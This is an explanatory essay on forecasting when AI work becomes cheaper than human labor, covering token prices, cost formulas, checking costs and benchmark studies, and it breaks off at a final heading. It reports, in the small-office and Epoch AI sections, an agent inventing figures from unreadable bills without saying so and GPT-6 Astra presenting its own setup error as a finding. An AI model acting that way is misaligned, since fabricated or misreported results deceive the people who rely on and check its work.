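# Forecasting when AI reasoning becomes cheaper than human labor per task

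## What a crossover forecast has to predict

The crossover for a given task is the date from which an acceptable AI result costs less than the same result from a person. Translating a contract, reconciling a month of invoices and fixing a bug in a program each have their own crossover date. The date has already passed for some tasks, while for others AI still costs several times as much as a person or can't do the work at any price. A forecast has to estimate how far apart the two costs are today and how fast the gap is closing.

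The crossover date matters because firms consider cost as well as capability when deciding whether to automate work. In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Damian Saccocio and Neil Thompson (2026) of MIT FutureTech, a research group on the economics of computing, argue that firms will hand work over when AI is cheaper than a person, and that a successful demonstration isn't enough. They start from their group's earlier study of computer vision, which covered about 1,000 visual tasks in roughly 800 US occupations. At the costs of the time, the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the wages paid for all those tasks. The obstacle was the fixed cost of building a system, which hardly depends on how much labor the system replaces. A camera system that spots spoiled ingredients is therefore affordable for a factory that bakes 70 million loaves a year but not for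 a corner bakery.

Language models have a much lower fixed cost, since a firm can rent a general-purpose model and pay by use, so we can infer little about them from the 23% figure. The same approach to the question still applies, as does the conclusion that the switch will come "task by task and firm by firm". A single date for AI as a whole is therefore the wrong thing to forecast.

### How providers charge for the work

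A company trains a model once, at great expense, and then runs it many times. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. According to *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, training costs are spread over all the users a model ever has, while inference costs recur with every use. A firm deciding whether to give AI one more task therefore mostly considers the price of inference.

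Providers charge for inference by the token, a chunk of text that a model reads or writes. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. Text going into the model (input) and text coming out (output) have separate rates, and output from OpenAI's recent models costs roughly five to eight times as much per token as input.

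The posted price is the public list price before discounts, and it may be higher or lower than what the provider spends to serve the model. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. One model can have several posted prices. Anthropic charges double for a faster version of the same model, and OpenAI's *Pricing* lists a half-price rate for work sent in batches.

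Reasoning models make the bill for a task harder to predict because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. The customer doesn't see these steps but pays for their tokens at the output rate. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, a single problem may take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and the customer can adjust how much effort the model uses. The guide's sample usage record shows 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, 1,024 of which were used for reasoning.

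The guide doesn't give a price for that record, but at GPT-5.5's posted price of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, for example, the request would cost about 3.6 cents. The visible answer, some 120 words long, accounts for half a cent, and hidden reasoning accounts for 3.1 cents. A model can also hit its token limit while still reasoning, and then the customer pays but gets no answer. So the length of an answer is a poor guide to its cost, and the price per token alone isn't much better.

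### Three quantities that go by the name of price

AI is getting cheaper every year by one measure and more expensive by another, which is why people make opposite claims about its cost.

One quantity to predict is the price of a token, which has not moved steadily in one direction across successive top models. On OpenAI's price list, a million output tokens cost $60 from GPT-4, $10 from GPT-5, $30 from GPT-5.5 and $50 from GPT-6 Astra. Extrapolating from the first two prices would have given forecasts far too low for the next two. Tokens from different models are also different products.

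The fixed-performance price avoids that problem. It is the lowest price at which any available model reaches a stated score or standard, so quality is held constant while the model and the number of tokens can change. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same. Although GPT-5.2's output tokens are more expensive, at $14 per million against $4.40 on OpenAI's current price list, the total cost of output at those prices falls from about $189 to $70, close to the threefold fall that Epoch AI reports.

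Frontier cost is what it costs to run the most capable model of the day on the hardest tasks it can do. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, including Thompson, 2025) measured this on three benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found it rising by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, while the fixed-performance price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Both can happen at once because a small gain in frontier performance can take an enormous amount of extra inference. If tokens get 10 times cheaper but the next improvement needs 100 times as many, the total cost rises tenfold.

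The prices in this example are invented but keep the same proportions. This year the best model costs $10 per million tokens, and the hardest task it can do takes 100,000 tokens, so it costs $1. Next year tokens cost $1 per million, so the same task costs 10 cents. But next year's best model can also do a harder task, which takes 10 million tokens and costs $10.

| Quantity | This year | Next year | Change |
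| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of a million tokens | $10 | $1 | 10 times cheaper |
| Fixed-performance price (this year's task) | $1 | $0.10 | 10 times cheaper |
| Frontier cost (hardest task of the day) | $1 | $10 | 10 times more expensive |

Something similar happened on a very small scale in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at 80% of its predecessor's token price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. In *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) had the new model and its predecessor draw a pelican riding a bicycle at several effort settings. At the "high" setting, the drawing cost 11.55 cents on the new model and 18.37 cents on the old one. At the maximum setting, it cost 88.71 cents on the new model and 63.21 cents on the old one. Given the token prices, these costs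 imply that the new model used about 75% more tokens at the maximum setting. One drawing per setting can't establish a trend, but it shows that a task can cost more even when the token price falls.

A crossover forecast mainly has to predict the fixed-performance price, because the standard for an acceptable result stays the same. An invoice reconciliation that is good enough in 2026 will be good enough in 2028. Frontier cost matters at first, when AI has only just become able to do a task. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that AI developers might reach a new capability by spending so much on inference that nobody would pay for it in practice. He compares such systems to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but aren't practical. If that is right, a forecast based only on what AI can do will put the crossover too early, because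 it leaves out the time it takes for the cost to fall.

Epoch AI, replying to Ord, thinks the wait for prices to fall may be fairly short. Suppose a complex programming job costs $50,000 when an AI system can first do it. At the fast end of Epoch AI's estimates, the job would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that. Ord mostly describes the price when a capability arrives, while Epoch AI describes how the price changes afterwards, so the two don't flatly disagree and a forecast needs both.

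The cost of the hardest tasks AI can do can rise without AI becoming more expensive relative to human labor, because those tasks are getting longer, and longer tasks also cost more when people do them. Ord points out that if the length of the tasks AI can do and the cost of doing them both triple each year, AI's cost stays at the same multiple of the human cost.

### The simplest forecast

That multiple is the cost ratio, R, which is the AI cost of a task divided by the human cost. If R is 10, AI costs ten times as much as a person. If R is below 1, the crossover has already happened. We also need the annual reduction factor, g, which is how many times cheaper the AI result becomes in a year. If g is 10, the cost falls by 90% in a year, and if g is 2, it falls by 50%.

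Suppose that the human cost stays where it is and that g is the same every year. After t years the cost ratio is R divided by g multiplied by itself t times, or R/gᵗ. The crossover comes when this reaches 1, which means gᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln(R) / ln(g)

If a task costs $500 with AI and $50 with a person, then R = 10. With g = 10, t = ln(10)/ln(10) = 1, so the crossover is one year away, when the AI cost will have fallen to $50.

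If the AI cost were $5,000 instead, the wait would be two years. A gap ten times as large adds only one year because the cost falls by a constant factor each year, not a constant dollar amount. A task can therefore look far too expensive for AI and still be close to its crossover, if g really is that high.

The forecast depends heavily on that proviso. With R still at 10, a reduction factor of 5 puts the crossover about 17 months away. On a single benchmark, Gundlach and colleagues found factors of 1.7 and 31, depending on whether they looked at the weakest or the strongest group of models. A factor of 1.7 would put the crossover more than four years away, and a factor of 31 would put it eight months away.

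### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that AI can do the task. If every model fails, R is undefined, and lower token prices don't change that. A forecast for such a task must also estimate when a model will first succeed and what the cost ratio will be then. If the first success comes two years from now at ten times the human cost, and g = 10, the crossover is three years from now.

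It also assumes that g stays constant, and Epoch AI gives reasons why the fall might slow down. Part of the fall comes from training small models to imitate large ones, and models below a certain size may be unable to do general-purpose work competently, however well they are trained. The small models also seem to be more brittle than the large ones, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may overstate how fast real work is getting cheaper.

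A crossover forecast also has to include the cost of checking AI output. Saccocio and Thompson report that experienced workers graded AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and that the most capable models produced work usable without changes about two-thirds of the time. A firm has to pay someone to find and fix the rest, and that person's wages don't fall when tokens get cheaper.

A forecast also has to account for changes in wages. Ordinary wage growth barely matters when AI costs are falling tenfold a year. In the one-year example, a 3% annual raise brings the crossover forward by about five days. It would matter much more if AI costs were falling slowly. AI can also raise or lower the wage its cost is compared with. Saccocio and Thompson note that taxi drivers' pay fell after satellite navigation made their knowledge of the streets less valuable, while proofreaders' pay rose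 after software took over the routine checking and left them with the harder part. A fall in pay delays the crossover because AI costs must then fall further to match it.

The company selling an AI model sets its price. OpenAI's September 2026 price list described the rate for one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as promotional and committed to it only until 21 November. A firm that switched to AI because of such a rate could find human labor cheaper again when the promotion ended. Prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the cost of computing. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra both came out in November 2026, and both went from $10 and $50 per million tokens to $8 and $40. Competition seems a likelier explanation than both companies' costs falling by exactly a fifth in the same month.

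## Costing one acceptable result from AI and from a person

The cost ratio for a task compares the cost per accepted result from AI with the cost per accepted result from a person. This cost is the total spending on attempts, checking and repair, divided by the number of results good enough to use. The price of one AI attempt leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which ones failed.

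### What a person costs

The human cost, H, depends mainly on how long the task takes and what an hour of the worker's time costs. In the US, the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes wages by occupation. Employers also pay for benefits and payroll taxes, so the wage alone understates H. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, multiply wages by about 1.45 to cover these costs, using the Bureau's ratio.

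Suppose a worker earns $41.40 an hour and costs the employer about $60 an hour. A task that takes 90 minutes then costs $90. If the worker has to redo one result in ten from scratch, each accepted result costs $90/0.9, or $100. H also includes the cost of any time a supervisor spends reading the work.

Task time is the hardest number to find because official statistics don't record how many minutes a task takes. Li and colleagues divided each occupation's working hours among its tasks according to each task's importance to the job. This is a rough substitute, since an important task may be quick. It's better to time several qualified people doing the task. Another option is a fixed-price quote from a freelancer, which already includes their overhead.

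When human costs are not readily available, researchers have to estimate them. For benchmark questions, Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, used the question writers' figures for time and pay where they could. For problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, they used the contest's time limit of three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each. That may well be too short, since few contestants solve all 15.

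Erol and colleagues also assume that qualified experts are almost always right. Li and colleagues surveyed 3,778 people about occupations they knew, asked how often workers make mistakes on particular tasks, and used that error rate as the standard for AI. This comparison is fairer for most work, because a firm that accepts occasional mistakes from a person but only perfect work from AI is comparing the costs of meeting two different standards.

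### What an AI attempt costs

The cost of an acceptable result from AI depends on the computing cost of an attempt (c), the cost of checking it (r), and the probability that it succeeds (p).

The value of c is hard to guess for an AI agent, which works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as a file editor. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical conversation about code. Most of the extra tokens were input, because agents feed the whole history of their work back into the model at every step.

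Providers usually charge less for input that the model has recently processed, so token counts can be a poor guide to cost. Smékal (2026) ran one model, Kimi K3, 2,700 times on five tasks from the same benchmark in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* Output made up 2.7% of the tokens but 51% of the bill. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, found that input accounted for most of the cost. The split between input and output costs depends on the provider's prices and on how much input qualifies for the discount, so a forecaster has to price new input, repeated input and output separately.

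The cost also varies when the same model repeats the same task. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, though in the extreme case runs differed by a factor of 30 in total tokens. Smékal's repeats had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34, so roughly two-thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. With that spread, the most expensive of four runs would typically cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, which is close to the average Bai and colleagues found.

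Paying for a longer run doesn't reliably improve the result. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the next and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, the agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. The user also pays for failed runs, which can be the longest. Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on tasks that every model failed than on those every model solved. Averaging only the successful runs will therefore make c too low.

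The time a person needs for a task predicts c poorly. Experts had sorted the 500 tasks by how long a programmer would take, and about 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. Two tasks with the same human cost can therefore have different cost ratios. The models also predicted their own token use poorly. Their estimates had a correlation of at most 0.39 with actual use and were usually too low.

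Running a task once gives a better estimate of its cost than extrapolating from other tasks. Smékal used results from four tasks to predict the cost of a fifth under various instructions and effort settings, and the typical error was 161%. After one trial run of the fifth task, which cost 11 cents, the error fell to 36%. Ten trial runs reduced it only to 25%.

Smékal also found that cutting a full description of the task down to a bare summary raised the cost by about 30%. The average run cost only 56 cents even at the highest effort setting, so writing the full description saves about 17 cents, which is ten seconds' pay for the $60-an-hour worker in the example.

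### Retrying or falling back on a person

Suppose a firm keeps retrying until AI succeeds, that each attempt has the same chance of success, and that checking catches every bad result. Call the expected cost V. The firm pays c + r for the first attempt. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails, and the firm is back where it started, with the same expected cost still ahead. So V = (c + r) + (1 − p)V, which gives the retry rule:

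V = (c + r) / p

If p is two-thirds, a success takes 1.5 attempts on average, so the firm pays for 1.5 attempts and 1.5 checks.

Erol and colleagues use a simpler version, the cost-of-pass, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the probability of a correct answer. If a model never succeeds, its cost-of-pass is infinite. The frontier cost-of-pass is the lowest figure available for each problem, counting a human expert as one of the options. The formula omits r because benchmark questions come with an answer key. Leaving it out is reasonable for comparing models on mathematics problems, but in most paid work nobody has the answer in advance.

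A firm might instead let AI try once and give the task to a person if it fails. The firm then always pays c + r, and pays H in the share of cases where AI fails. This is the fallback rule:

cost = c + r + (1 − p)H

AI is worth trying when this cost is less than H, which simplifies to c + r < pH. The retry rule gives the same condition, because (c + r)/p < H exactly when c + r < pH.

This example uses invented costs. A person costs $100 per task and an AI attempt costs $3. Checking the AI's result takes 20 minutes of a $60-an-hour worker's time, so it costs r = $20. The AI succeeds with probability two-thirds, close to the share of AI work that Saccocio and Thompson report as usable without changes. If a person does the task whenever the AI fails, the expected cost is $3 + $20 + (1/3 × $100) = $56.33. The table shows what happens if computing becomes 13 times cheaper or free.

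| Computing cost per attempt | One attempt, then a person | Retry until success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $3.00 | $56.33 | $34.50 |
| $0.23 | $53.56 | $30.35 |
| Free | $53.33 | $30.00 |

Making computing 13 times cheaper saves $2.77 with the fallback and $4.15 with retries. Almost all of the remaining cost is human labor, which cheaper tokens can't reduce. With retries, that labor is all checking, and with the fallback it is $20 of checking and $33.33 of redoing the work that AI got wrong. If each check cost more than $66.67, AI would cost more than the person even with free computing.

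The annual reduction factor therefore applies only to c, the one part of an AI result's cost that falls with the price of inference. Better models can still lower the floor by succeeding more often. If p rose from two-thirds to 95% in the example, the fallback cost would drop from $56.33 to $28, saving ten times as much as the 13-fold fall in computing costs.

This also changes which techniques are worth paying for. Erol and colleagues tested majority voting, in which a model answers the same question three or four times and the most common answer is used. It didn't reduce the frontier cost-of-pass on any of their six benchmarks. But if voting tripled the computing cost in the worked example to $9 and raised p to 75%, the cost-of-pass would rise from $4.50 to $12, while the fallback cost, which includes the human labor, would fall from $56.33 to $54.

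*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) includes the same floor in a model of how AI affects employment. In the model, a task takes a person one hour. Doing it with AI takes some computing, including any retries, plus v hours of human review and correction for each acceptable result. Firms choose AI when its total cost is no more than an hour's wage. Since the reviewer earns the same wage, the ratio of AI cost to human cost can never fall below v, however high wages go or however cheap computing gets.

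Esposito and Zhang set v at 0.20, so AI would cost a fifth as much as a person even if computing were free. This value is an assumption and may be too low for some work. In the worked example, the human labor in each accepted result is 30% of H with retries and 53% with the fallback.

### When a cheap model costs more

Checking costs also affect which model a firm should buy. On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, a model that anyone can download and run. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks in an internal coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Ergo cost a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 in that test.

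To see which is the better buy, suppose that an attempt costs $1 with Ergo and $10 with Opus 5.5. The dollar amounts are invented, but they keep the reported ratio. With rounded pass rates of 65% and 85%, the retry rule gives these costs per accepted result:

| Cost of each check | Ergo | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | $1.54 | $11.76 |
| $10 | $16.92 | $23.53 |
| $28.25 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
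| $60 | $93.85 | $82.35 |

Ergo is far cheaper if a computer can check the result for free, as when a program only has to pass a set of tests. Its advantage shrinks as checking gets more expensive, because its lower pass rate means more checks per success. The two models cost the same when a check costs about 28 times as much as an Ergo attempt, and above that the model that costs more per attempt is cheaper per success. At these prices, the break-even check takes 28 minutes of the $60-an-hour worker's time.

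With one AI attempt and a human fallback, the checking cost doesn't affect the choice of model, because the firm pays for one check either way. The choice depends on H, the cost of having a person do the task when the AI fails. Opus 5.5 costs $9 more per attempt but fails 20 percentage points less often, so it is cheaper overall when H is above $45.

These thresholds depend heavily on the tasks. Amazon drew its internal test from its own businesses, and its announcement reports quite different results on other tests. On DeepSWE, another software test, Ergo passed 74.2% of tasks and Opus 5.5 passed 71.3%. On Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo passed 21.3% and Opus 5.5 passed 61.2%. If the tenfold cost difference held on both tests, Ergo would be cheaper per acceptable result on DeepSWE whatever checking cost, but Opus 5.5 would become cheaper on Terminal-Bench Science once a check cost about four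 times as much as an Ergo attempt.

### Are the attempts independent?

There is good reason to doubt the retry rule's assumption that a failed attempt doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, all eight models solved the same 230 of the 500 tasks, and all eight failed another 100.

Independent outcomes couldn't produce both numbers. If eight equally good models failed independently, each would have to fail about 82% of the time for all eight to fail on a fifth of the tasks, but only about 9% of the time for all eight to succeed on 46% of them. Some tasks must therefore be easy for all of these models and others beyond all of them. Some of the 100 tasks that all eight failed may have faulty tests that reject correct work, but retrying wouldn't help with those either.

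A second attempt is worth making if c + r < qH, where q is the chance that it succeeds given that the first failed. In the worked example, q has to be above 23%. If attempts were independent, q would be 67% and the firm should try again. If the same tasks fail every time, q is zero and each retry wastes $23. The $34.50 in the table is therefore a best case, and a cautious forecast should use the $56.33.

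A single success rate p, averaged over different tasks, can also be wrong for the individual tasks. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, gave 23 models eight small tasks from economics experiments. The average success rate was 100% for adding three numbers and 25% for a six-by-six Sudoku.

The retry rule underestimates the cost when p is an average over tasks of different difficulty. Suppose AI always succeeds on half of a firm's tasks and succeeds a third of the time on the other half. The average p is two-thirds, so with the costs in the worked example, the rule gives $34.50 per accepted result. But an accepted result actually costs $23 on the easy tasks and $69 on the hard ones, an average of $46. The fallback rule avoids this error because its cost depends only on the average failure rate.

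Trying a different model may help more than retrying the same one. GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudokus in the tests by Belotti and colleagues. Choosing the best model for each task gave an average success rate of 93.1%, compared with 82.5% for the best single model. But a firm has to know in advance which model suits which task, and switching models wouldn't have helped on the 100 software tasks that all eight models failed.

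### Errors that checking misses

Both rules also assume that the checker catches every bad result. Suppose the checker in the worked example lets through one bad result in ten. Each attempt then has a 70% chance of acceptance, and with retries the cost per accepted result falls from $34.50 to $32.86. Careless checking makes AI look cheaper, even though almost 5% of accepted results are wrong. If each of those errors costs $500 to fix later, the true cost per accepted result is about $57.

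Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on the cost of an undetected error. A firm that accepted every result in this example would pay $3 for each and get a third of them wrong. Accepting everything is still cheaper than checking everything and retrying the failures if a mistake costs less than about $95. The checking floor therefore matters most where mistakes are expensive, as in a tax return. A rough summary that someone will read once may not need a check.

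People make undetected mistakes too, and H should include them. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds a cost for risk to both sides before comparing them. For people it covers errors, absence and staff turnover, and for AI it covers unreliability, breaches of regulations and damage to the firm's reputation. AI can therefore be cheaper to run but cost more overall. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate the size of these costs. Esposito and Zhang leave out these costs by assuming that AI and people deliver the same accepted output. A firm can estimate its own miss rate by planting known errors in a sample of work and counting how many its reviewers find.

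### Setup costs and partial automation

Before a firm can use AI for a task, it may have to connect the model to its systems, write instructions and assemble test cases. If setup costs F and the firm uses the system N times, setup adds F/N to the cost of each use. In the worked example, AI with a human fallback saves $43.67 per task, so the firm would recover a $10,000 setup cost after 229 tasks. If it did the task only 100 times, setup would add $100 to the cost of each task, making AI $56.33 more expensive per task than the person.

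Setup costs also affect how much of a task to automate. Li and colleagues modeled this for 420 tasks that depend on vision, such as inspecting vehicles, for which a firm has to train a system on its own examples. High accuracy gets expensive quickly. In one illustration with only two possible answers, a small system replaces 80% of the human work on the visual part of a task, while a larger one that takes about 100 times as much computing to train replaces 91%. The firm should stop improving the system when the next gain in accuracy would cost more than the labor it saves, and let people do the rest.

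Li and colleagues calculate that automation is worthwhile for only 10.8% of the pay that goes to this kind of work when each firm has to build its own system, with 2.4 percentage points from full automation and 8.4 from partial automation. If one shared system served the whole economy, the total would be 99.6%, with 95.8% fully automated.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement even in the long run, but their own figures suggest that this depends on whether one firm or the whole economy pays for the system's accuracy. Full automation is nearly always cheapest if the cost is shared across the economy, while a firm paying alone often does better to automate only part of the work. The economy-wide figure is an upper bound, since it assumes that one system can do the same job everywhere. Rented language models are closer to the shared case, although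 each firm still pays for its own setup and checking.

Partial automation with a language model often means that a person repairs a flawed draft. The fallback rule instead treats a failed attempt as worthless, so the person starts again at the full cost H. If the person could fix a failed draft for $40, the cost in the worked example would fall from $56.33 to $36.33.

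## What measured comparisons of AI and human cost show

On small, well-defined tasks, an AI attempt usually costs a few percent of what a person charges, and sometimes less than 1%. On larger projects, clients would reject most of what AI delivers, so the cost per accepted result can be higher than the human price. For the longest tasks that AI can do, estimates range from about 3% to 300% of the human cost, mostly because people calculate the costs differently.

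### Small office tasks

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The tasks included checking attendance records and designing a company's landing page. Four AI agents did the same tasks, and a program scored everyone's work at a series of checkpoints. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task running on GPT-4o and $2.39 on Claude Sonnet 4, or about 4% and 10% of what the freelancers charged.

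These ratios compare the cost of attempts, including failed ones, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. Some failures were also hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning the problem.

A firm would therefore have to check the work. If a worker paid $60 an hour takes ten minutes to check each attempt, an attempt with Claude Sonnet 4 costs $12.39 including the check, and the agent has to succeed half the time to be worth trying. Without the check, it would only have to succeed one time in ten.

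The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of their recorded sessions involved AI. Those who used it for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those who didn't. Those who handed it the whole task took 17.7% longer, partly because they had to check and debug the result. They may also have been less skilled to begin with, which could explain some of the slowdown.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) includes the cost of checking AI's work. Experienced professionals compared AI's work with an expert's on tasks from 44 occupations, without knowing which was which. The expert took about seven hours and cost about $361 per task, while GPT-5 cost less than a dollar. But reviewing GPT-5's work cost about $86 in an expert's time, and GPT-5 matched or beat the expert only about 39% of the time.

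If an expert redoes the tasks GPT-5 fails, the average cost is about $307, or 15% less than having the expert do everything. If GPT-5 could retry until it succeeded, the cost would be about $222. Although GPT-5 is hundreds of times cheaper per attempt, the total cost is therefore still 0.6 to 0.85 times that of using the expert alone.

Those scores were from 2025, and by December of that year OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts on about 71% of tasks. If the other costs stayed the same, the ratio with a human fallback would drop to 0.53. Even if the model never failed, the $86 review would remain, which is 24% of the expert's cost. That is close to the 20% that Esposito and Zhang assume for review in their employment model.

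The computing cost of small programming tasks is now very low. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models three times on each of 21 tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs, and the 63 runs cost $75 in total. That is $1.29 per success, or the price of about 78 seconds of the $60-an-hour worker's time. The previous version, Claude Fable 5, cost $2.56 per success. Kryukov and Petrov don't give a human cost, but few programming jobs take a person less than 78 seconds. Whether AI is cheaper here therefore depends almost entirely on how long someone spends checking the code.

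### Whole freelance projects

AI does much worse on larger jobs. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had completed, including architectural plans, animated videos and computer games. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few very large projects raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $632.60.

Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika and colleagues considered scoring each project against a detailed list of requirements but found that work could meet every requirement and still fall short of professional standards.

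The best agent of 2025, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the best score at 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so today's best score is probably higher.

To turn such scores into money, Mazeika and colleagues define a measure called autoflation, which is the percentage by which AI reduces the cost of the whole set of projects. For each project they take the cheapest acceptable option, whether that is the professional or one of the AI agents:

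autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs) / (sum of the human costs)

If no AI produces acceptable work, the project counts at its full human price. Suppose two projects cost $100 and $900 when people do them, and AI can do only the first, for $10. The total falls from $1,000 to $910, so autoflation is 9%. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, instead defines cost savings as the average of the percentage saved on each project. That would be 45% here, because both projects count equally despite their different prices.

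In 2025, autoflation was close to zero. Manus's accepted projects were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%. Even if no two agents had succeeded on the same project and all of them had cost nothing to run, autoflation would have been less than 5%.

Manus's accepted projects were also cheaper than average, making up 2.5% of all projects but only 1.2% of their total value. If the same holds for Fable 5, and if each project cost $150, the Center for AI Safety's spending limit, Fable 5 alone would give autoflation of about 4%. If its accepted projects were of average value instead, autoflation would be about 12%.

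But Autoflation counts AI spending only on projects where AI succeeds, as though the client knew in advance which projects to hand over. A client who tried AI on every project would pay for every attempt and every check. The next table shows the cost per accepted result for such a client, assuming that each attempt used its full spending limit and that a worker paid $60 an hour spent 11.4 minutes on each check, the average for evaluators in the original study.

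| Model | Share accepted | Spending limit per project | Cost per accepted result | Ratio to the average human cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $1,022 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $737 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $982 | 1.6 |

The ratios probably overstate the cost of computing, because the Center for AI Safety set the limits so that most projects would finish without reaching them. They probably understate the cost of checking, because the evaluators could compare the AI's work with a professional's finished work, which a client wouldn't have. If the accepted projects were again cheaper than average, the fair human cost would be lower and the ratios higher. So although AI is plainly cheaper on many of the projects where it succeeds, it may or may not be cheaper for a client who tries it on every project.

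Replacing the human evaluator with an AI would cut the cost of checking, but the Center for AI Safety found that its automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, nearly three times the share that people accepted. For example, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice, and AI agents are still poor at using 3D software.

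Some of the rise in scores since 2025 also came from spending more. The original tests allowed $30 per project, and the newer ones allowed $50 or $150. The newer tests also added a second agent that criticized the first agent's work until it had no more objections or the money ran out. The scores therefore don't measure how much AI has improved at a fixed cost.

The comparison also depends on whose pay is used. The average cost and time of projects in the Remote Labor Index work out to about $22 an hour, while studies of software work often assume a US engineer paid $100 an hour or more. Applying an engineer's rate of $120 an hour to these freelance projects would overstate the ratio of human cost to AI cost more than fivefold.

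### Research work at Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, which ranges from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The October 2026 round had 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which came out in November, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models along with four others, and again none met the employee standard.

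Hong and colleagues say Epoch AI would have rejected every one of these results or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. A score of 65% therefore did not mean a 65% chance that a firm could use the result without changes. That chance was close to zero, so AI could save money only if fixing its drafts took less time than writing from scratch.

Fixing errors in AI work takes expertise. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models. A reviewer would have to understand the experiment well to catch that mistake, and such a reviewer costs about as much per hour as the person who would otherwise have done the work.

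On the other hand, the test leaves out work that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a benchmark drops tasks once AI can do them, its score will understate how much of the job has already reached the crossover.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the agents it uses for research completed 46% of their tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

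That $2,400 would pay for 40 hours of the $60-an-hour worker's time, or eight hours of a hypothetical researcher's time at $300 an hour. Compared with the researcher, the AI would pay for itself if it produced as much accepted work each day as the researcher would in an eight-hour day. But OpenAI presumably pays less than list price for its own models, and researchers with plenty of computing may run experiments that nobody would have paid a person to do. The $2,400 is evidence that a leading AI company finds heavy use worthwhile, but it doesn't establish the ratio of AI cost to human cost.

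### Ord's hourly costs

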